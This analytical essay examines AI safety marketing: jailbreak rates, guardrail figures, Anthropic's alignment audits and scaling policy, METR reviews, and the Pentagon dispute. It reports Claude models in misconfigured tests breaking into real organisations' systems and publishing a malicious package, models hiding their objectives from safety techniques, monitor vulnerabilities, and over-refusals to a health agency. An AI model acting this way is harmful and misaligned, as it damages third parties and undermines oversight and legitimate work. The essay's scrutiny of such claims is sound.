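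Conley and Chang disclosed far more than Cisco had about R1, including sample sizes and margins of error. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives GPT-5.4's result a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within a conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the margin would be nearly 9 points. Gemini 3 Pro would still be far behind Claude Opus 4.5, so the large differences are convincing, but the order of Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite would be uncertain.

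According to the report's subtitle, closed models "collapse under iterative pressure". That is a fair description of Gemini 3 Pro, but all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test than on single prompts. Extra turns alone can't make attacks less successful, because an attacker can always stop after one. The two tests must therefore differ in other ways, such as the requests they contain, so GPT-5.4's ninefold increase can't be attributed entirely to persistence.

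Cisco also observed that the gap between the two tests tended to be wider for developers that emphasise capability in public and narrower for those that emphasise safety. The study covered only five developers, so this is weak evidence at best.

The team chose the prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, and Conley and Chang caution that the results don't estimate real-world rates. They also say they tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. They count answers containing profanity or specialised advice as successful attacks, though many customers would want such answers. The report leaves the details of how answers were judged to Cisco's wider evaluation process, and it includes no test of harmless inputs.

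It has no figure for AI Defense either. Conley and Chang write that a uniform filter applied after the model "will often underperform" defences designed for particular kinds of attack, so a customer would want to know which kinds of attack AI Defense stops and how often.

The study does make a good argument for testing whole conversations. Conley and Chang cite the finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, and that resistance to attackers who adapt is one of the exceptions. They thus use the accusation of safetywashing to argue for a different kind of test, which Cisco sells. Other companies permanently display the results of such testing. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, for instance, ranks models by their resistance to attack using the company's own testing product.

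### Amazon's "up to 88%" and "up to 99%"

Guardrail sellers publish figures for their own products, but often with less supporting evidence than the figures for the models they criticise. On its product page *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises to help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content" (text and images). The page doesn't give the test set, the number of attempts, who or what judged the results, or the false-alarm rate. It also calls the filters "industry-leading" without naming a competitor.

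Taken literally, a claim that a filter blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content gives only a maximum, and even at that rate about one harmful item in eight gets through. A filter that blocked 88% of violent images and 30% of all other harmful content would satisfy the claim. For it to be true, the seller must have reached 88% at least once, under conditions it should be able to describe. But many buyers would expect roughly 88%, and American law holds a seller to every reasonable meaning of a claim, so it is safer for the seller to have evidence that buyers can expect that rate too.

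*Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an Amazon blog post reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, words the claim differently, saying the product blocks "up to 88% more" harmful content. Blocking 88% more would bring the total to 94% if a model's own training already stops half of such content, but to only about 38% if it stops a fifth. The same post says the product filters "over 75%" of invented answers in some uses. That is a stronger promise than a higher number preceded by "up to", because "over" sets a minimum while "up to" sets only a maximum.

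The missing false-alarm rate could matter more to a customer than the 88% catch rate. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 88% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. The filter would block 880 harmful prompts and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 23 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

The 99% figure is for a different feature, Automated Reasoning checks, which looks for false statements rather than jailbreaks. It translates a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules, into formal logic, then checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

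Amazon doesn't explain on the product page where the 99% comes from. Its researchers do report a figure above 99% in a paper on the feature, but for something they call soundness. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define this as 1 − r, where r is the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. On one set of test questions, the strictest version of the checker produced these results:

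| | Checker approved | Checker did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

The checker wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. It confirmed only 15% of the valid answers, and a checker that approved everything would have had an accuracy of 67%. A checker can easily raise its soundness by approving fewer answers, and one that approved none would score 100%.

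A cautious checker can still be useful. An airline, for example, may prefer to have staff review many good answers rather than promise refunds it doesn't owe. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking confirmed 622 valid answers but approved 49 invalid ones. However, a buyer who read "99% accuracy" would probably not expect the checker to leave about nine in ten answers unconfirmed, or one in 18 of its approvals to be wrong.

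If Amazon's 99% does refer to soundness, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it. If it comes from another test, Amazon should identify that test. The FTC has settled a case against Workado over the advertised accuracy of an AI product. Amazon also needed its evidence by August 2025, when it launched the feature. An earlier version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) came out that November, though Amazon could have had the results well before then.

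### The sellers' defence

Security companies can fairly reply that a weakness is real no matter who profits from finding it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They criticize comparisons between rates, but they regard attacks on models as valuable "existence proof" of a fault. One verified jailbreak shows that a model's training can fail, even if nobody knows how often it does.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has since supported Cisco's warning about DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* reports that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including help with terrorism and with chemical and biological weapons.

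The companies also say that publishing such results leads developers to repair their models. Sometimes it does, as when Anthropic acted on the technique that Amazon researchers had reported against Claude Fable 5. But FAR.AI found that a jailbreak already published for V4-Pro's predecessor still worked unchanged on the new model, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the flaw in response to the publicity. Customers who want to use V4-Pro therefore have a good reason to look for outside protection.

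The protection has to pass the same kind of test. In independent adaptive tests, where testers tailor their attacks to a particular defence, many published defences have proved much weaker than first reported. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's coding tool. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against the tool's automatic safety check and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. A security researcher then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The firm's 720 runs far outnumbered Cisco's 50, but the larger sample couldn't make up for leaving out the attacks that work.

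The benefit of a third-party guardrail also depends on the model it protects. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A company that uses Grok 4.5 may benefit a lot from an extra filter. A company that uses Fable 5 already has Anthropic's filters and their false alarms, so another filter would add more false alarms for a benefit that the seller has yet to measure.

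## Anthropic: selling safety, and warning of danger

Anthropic presents its safety work as a reason to buy its Claude models, while security companies tell customers that a developer's own safety work isn't enough. Anthropic also warns the public that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect that these warnings are advertising too, because calling a model dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

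Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, promises "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology", then warns that people could misuse a model this capable for "wide-reaching cyberattacks" or bioweapons. The page also reports that Mythos 5.2, the version with looser filters, scored 89.6% on a cybersecurity test called CVE Rediscovery. Anthropic is therefore also selling the ability that makes the safeguards necessary, at least to security teams that pass its vetting.

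### Four kinds of safety claim

Many of Anthropic's claims are about how Claude behaves in tests. The company writes, for instance, that Fable 5.2 "keeps itself honest on long runs" by building in controls and flagging results it can't reproduce. Only measurements over many long tasks could support this claim, and Anthropic usually makes such measurements itself.

Claims about resistance to misuse are easier to check, because outsiders can attack the finished product. FAR.AI, for example, tried to jailbreak Fable 5 and failed. Anthropic is more cautious about these claims when it addresses investors. It conceded in the filing for its planned share sale that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got round them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A safeguard can be both robust and incomplete, but customers who read only the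 product page see it described only as robust.

Anthropic is more open about the safeguards' drawbacks on the product page. It says there that it reroutes many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. When it launched Fable 5, it was less open about a limit on requests about building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic quickly revised this limit. Anthropic now either has the model refuse the request or passes it to a weaker model, and notifies the user in both cases. Under the FTC's theory of steering, telling the user determines whether such a restriction is lawful or deceptive.

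Company commitments are promises about Anthropic rather than about Claude. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) links the company's legal form to its "commitment to" AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company will have the power to choose most of the board.

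Anyone can verify these arrangements, but they determine only who makes the decisions. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not for AI safety.

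In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an outside auditor had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The auditor checks procedures, such as how the company assesses risks and who is responsible for them. A business customer may need the certificate for its own paperwork, but a company could follow excellent procedures and still release a model that behaves badly.

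### Tracing one claim to its source

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called it "the strongest-performing model we've tested to date" on the company's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic described the audit as its most comprehensive test of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its developers and users intend, so this is a careful way of calling Opus 5.5 its most aligned model.

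Anthropic designed and ran the audit. In such an audit, one AI model plays the user and sets up awkward or tempting situations, the model under test responds, and another AI model grades the transcripts for faults such as deception. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a public tool that works this way, so outsiders can at least try the method. Two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR (a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models for risk), also examined Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic mentions them in the sentence before its claim about the audit, so a hurried reader could easily think they had confirmed the result.

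Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. A test of that size can still miss rare faults. If 2,000 independent scenarios produced no case of a serious fault, the fault's true rate could be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. A fault that occurs in one task in 10,000 would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the audit, and a large customer could run 10,000 tasks quickly.

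Anthropic also warns investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour. It says its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline as a result", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This bears directly on the audit, but in the launch announcement Anthropic tells customers only that its alignment testing "still has limits".

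The system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), fills in some of what the announcement leaves out.

| Launch announcement | System card |
|---|---|
| Strongest model yet on the behavioural audit | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", the same level as for Fable 5.1 |
| More resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported |
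| Comes with the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models | Without those extra safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents |

The last row matters most to a customer. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, it helped with legitimate and borderline security work more often than the other models Anthropic tested, and it also complied with malicious requests more often. Security professionals might welcome that combination, and Anthropic's filters should stop some of the malicious requests in the finished product. But "strongest-performing" does not mean that the model itself is the least likely to help a criminal.

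The card's other results were mixed. The new model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on the subject of illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

Anthropic's claim about the audit is fairly good by the standards of AI advertising, because the company names the test and says that it ran the test itself. An advertisement that shortened the claim to "our most aligned model" would leave out both facts.

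Anthropic used the broader wording in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, quotes the company as calling it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". In the same document Anthropic wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Both statements can be true, because if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, the expected damage is two and a half times as high. A seller who quoted only the first statement would leave out what customers most need to know about the risk.

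### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, and to resume only when the measures caught up. The promise was valuable because keeping it could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

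In February 2026 Anthropic revised the framework and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new version relies more on published plans and on regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and what it is doing about them.

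The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals released equally dangerous models a few months later. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it could have foreseen that they might not stop. People who chose Anthropic as a supplier or employer partly because of the promise have some reason to feel misled. Changing a policy openly isn't deceptive in itself, though it would be deceptive to keep advertising the old promise.

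Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for tougher action on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause near specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute still ranked Anthropic first for safety. Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns, so a harsh verdict was likely, but readers can check this finding by comparing the companies' old policies with the new ones.

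Anthropic's leaders have since called for the industry to slow down together, under the slogan "pacing the frontier". After reading the company's filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside testers who work within the company) without waiting for anyone else, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. Buyers can therefore hold Anthropic to its promise of openness, but it no longer promises to stop on its own.

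### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during what Anthropic thought were contained tests. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical account by a consultant, Anthropic was running cybersecurity evaluations with an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test machines and left them connected to the open internet.

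By Brinsa's count, three Claude models used the connection to get into the systems of three organisations. At one, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious package in the public registry that Python programmers use. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

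What the incidents show about Claude's alignment is debatable. A model that believes it is attacking a simulated company, because its developer told it so, isn't clearly disobeying anyone, but a careful human tester who found what looked like real customer data would probably stop and ask. The incidents are much stronger evidence about Anthropic's competence at running tests. They matter for its marketing because most of its claims about Claude's conduct depend on tests it runs itself.

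Anthropic's defence is that its usual safeguards, which it had reduced or removed for these evaluations, would have blocked the attacks. This is plausible, and customers do get the version with safeguards. But if true, it shows that the filters work, not that the model itself has good judgment. It also doesn't explain why nobody noticed the attacks for three months.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It said it did so because it was less certain after the incidents. Three weeks later, it said it had broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

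Anthropic deserves some credit for publicly downgrading its own product, but neither "very low" nor "low" comes with a number, so a customer can't tell how large the change was. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment. But Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low.

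### What METR may see and publish

Outside testers can make such judgments more believable if they have enough access and can publish what they find. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review of the incidents with METR, which would see all the transcripts. By October METR was looking at Anthropic more broadly. METR's *Updates* includes its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the risks of automating AI research (5 November). METR also independently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October.

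METR, a nonprofit, published this work on its own website. The terms of its October access are unconfirmed, but earlier projects show how such arrangements work. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic published that report with some passages removed. METR says in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) that it read the unredacted version, judged the redactions against four criteria, starting with their scope, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence.

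This is a sensible compromise. Anthropic can keep secrets that would help attackers or competitors, and an outsider who has read them can object if Anthropic hides too much. Readers still have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

METR's independence seems to have grown. It examined the risks from AI systems used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies gave it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than developers had given it in earlier evaluations. Some of its findings have been unflattering. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

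According to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated in the October assessment that AI was making Anthropic's research progress about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic had said in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's best estimate was just below a doubling, but its range went well above it. Mowshowitz used the figure to argue that Anthropic should have declared that Mythos 5.2 had crossed one of the company's thresholds for AI that automates research.

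This kind of scrutiny, which an advertisement can't easily get, makes the claims in Anthropic's Risk Reports more credible than those on its launch pages. The main weakness is that Anthropic gives the access voluntarily and can take it away, so a tester that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A regulator doesn't depend on being invited. The FTC is investigating several AI companies and plans to ask METR for information too.

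### Danger as a selling point

Even before Anthropic was founded, people suspected AI companies of using fear as advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version out of concern about malicious uses such as fake news. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been reasonable given what people knew in February, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than the press had suggested.

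Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access, which they could use to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing was due to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

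*Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers were sceptical of Anthropic's emphasis on safety and saw it as a way to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. Their suspicion is understandable, because a product that only a few organisations may use gets a lot of attention, and the company that gave the warning would later sell the public version. But withholding the model also meant two months without sales to the public. The same article describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a significant improvement, especially at coding, so the warning was at least about a model with unusual abilities.

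Companies now commonly introduce powerful models through restricted releases. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. They wanted Wall Street to see fast-growing businesses and governments to see acceptable risks. Announcing that a model is powerful, dangerous and under control can serve both purposes.

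A different charge is that Anthropic frightens people to get regulation that suits it. In October 2025 the White House's David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported was aimed at companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

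That reply deals well with the complaint about startups. It is less convincing about Anthropic's larger rivals, since a law requiring long safety reports would cost less to obey for a company that already publishes them. If Anthropic was trying to win over the government, it has done badly. It is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. This doesn't disprove Sacks's charge, since the strategy he describes may have failed, but it does show that warning about AI has hurt Anthropic as well as helped it.

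### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's securities filing is a useful check on its warnings because the incentives are different. A company that hides a serious risk from investors may have to compensate them later, while one that exaggerates its risks may have to sell its shares for less. Nolan reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

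Anthropic kept its public warnings in the filing, which one might not expect if they were only publicity, but it softened them. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing uses less confident wording. It attributes the fear of catastrophe to concerns that people have raised "both within our organization" and outside it, and only about AI that lacks appropriate safeguards.

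Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing because it wants to sound like a normal company. Another critic accuses it of exaggerating the danger to the public. Both complaints could be true, since a company could adjust its tone for investors and for the public. Anthropic could answer both by giving everyone the same estimate of the danger and the same reasons for it.

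Some of the filing's warnings are also easier to assess than the general fear of extinction. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Its system cards describe the tests behind that judgment. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams used the model to work on biological research plans. Graders estimated that repeating the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. On this evidence, the model is a strong research assistant, but Anthropic has not yet shown that it can do an expert's job in this field.

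### Two announcements about cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, offers a better comparison because experts can check whether an attack works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results its researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic said neither result affected any system in use.

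*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the HAWK and AES results differ as evidence. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. The AES result speeds up an attack that is still impractical, so nobody can confirm it just by running it. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem. The announcement was good publicity for Claude, and the HAWK result was also about as well substantiated as such a claim can be.

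On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made a more serious announcement with far less detail. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

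The two companies' statement resembled the GPT-2 announcement in asking the public to believe that unreleased products had done something alarming, but this time governments were already involved. The companies had told the US government first, and three days before the statement the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The agency agreed that there was no immediate threat.

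The British confirmation is strong evidence because the agency employs specialists who can judge the mathematics and has no AI model to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and neither gains much by vouching for the other. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, an expense that would make little sense if they thought the finding was trivial.

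The confirmation establishes that the weaknesses exist, but not how much the AI systems contributed and how much their human users did. That matters for advertising, because a buyer who wants to know whether the next Claude model is exceptionally good at mathematics will need to see the methods, which the companies have good reason to keep secret for now.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

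A warning can help a company's business and still be true. Anthropic could sincerely believe that Mythos Preview was dangerous and also know that saying so would attract customers. Examining the content of the warning and the evidence for it is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. "Our model is too dangerous to release" includes a factual claim about what the model can do. A company that uses this claim to sell a product should support it with the same standard of evidence as any other claim about performance.

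By this standard, the announcements differ greatly. In 2019, OpenAI had samples of GPT-2's writing but little evidence that people would misuse it on a large scale. For the HAWK attack, Anthropic had something outsiders could run. A government agency confirmed the December weaknesses, though the public could not check the mathematics. A bare statement that AI might end humanity has no comparable test, even if the people who make it are sincere and turn out to be right.

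The Fable 5.2 product page lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test, next to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from the two scores which model is better at hacking, whether they take the table as an advertisement or a warning.

Predictions with dates are another good sign, because they can be proved wrong. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of the signatories sell the defences that hospitals would need, so they had a commercial reason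 to sign. But the letter gives a rough date for the attacks, so anyone will be able to check the prediction by late 2027.

Secrecy makes a company's warning harder to check, but not impossible. If the company can't safely publish the details of a flaw, it can publish a hash of its report with the warning. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the report's contents. Once the flaw is fixed, the company can release the report, and anyone can check that it matches the hash, which shows that the company had the finding when it gave the warning.

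## The Pentagon dispute and other evidence of what buyers do with safety claims

In early 2026, two groups of buyers, the Pentagon and the public, reacted to Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon called the company a risk to national security and tried to cut it off from every defence contractor. A day later, Claude was the top free iPhone app in the United States. Court records and market data only partly support the conclusion that the government punished safety and the public rewarded it.

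### What Anthropic refused

The dispute was about a contract, not about how Claude answers questions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude: safety training, filters that can intervene during use, and a usage policy that customers accept. National security customers got a separate model, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software could not block anything or report to Anthropic. The limits on weapons and surveillance were terms of the usage policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

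The military's version of the policy had always contained both limits, and defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In that time the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and one of the four AI contracts it awarded in July 2025. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

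In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The point about the law is a political judgment, but the claims about reliability are factual, and the department could check them because it already tested each new version of Claude before using it.

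Amodei's warning about reliability is more believable than most claims in AI marketing, because a seller has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But Anthropic also advertises its principles, and its public refusal was bound to draw attention to them.

### The break

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts |
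| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bans military contractors from dealing with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
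| 26 March | The California court suspends the government's measures |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would imply that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the second that it is essential.

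Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The word "woke" came from the argument about political slant in chatbots, which was unrelated to either disputed limit.

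### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a procurement law meant for saboteurs. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The government did not rebut this evidence and then argued instead that it could not trust the company.

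Officials' conduct also undermined the claim of danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

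The Washington appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable. The majority also rejected the free speech claim.

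Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers people who sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (Kappler, 2026) explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not qualify. Kappler fears that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk. He works for a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his worry follows directly from the majority's definition.

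The law in the California case is worded more narrowly. It refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, a description that is hard to apply to an American supplier that states its terms openly. The two courts could therefore both be right about what their statutes mean, but they disagree about whether the designation punished Anthropic for speaking out.

Katsas's fear of an over-constrained model has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Over-refusal can hurt a public health agency, and it could do far more harm in a war. But Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the agency was not using Claude Gov. Removing two clauses from a contract also would not have changed what the commercial model refused.

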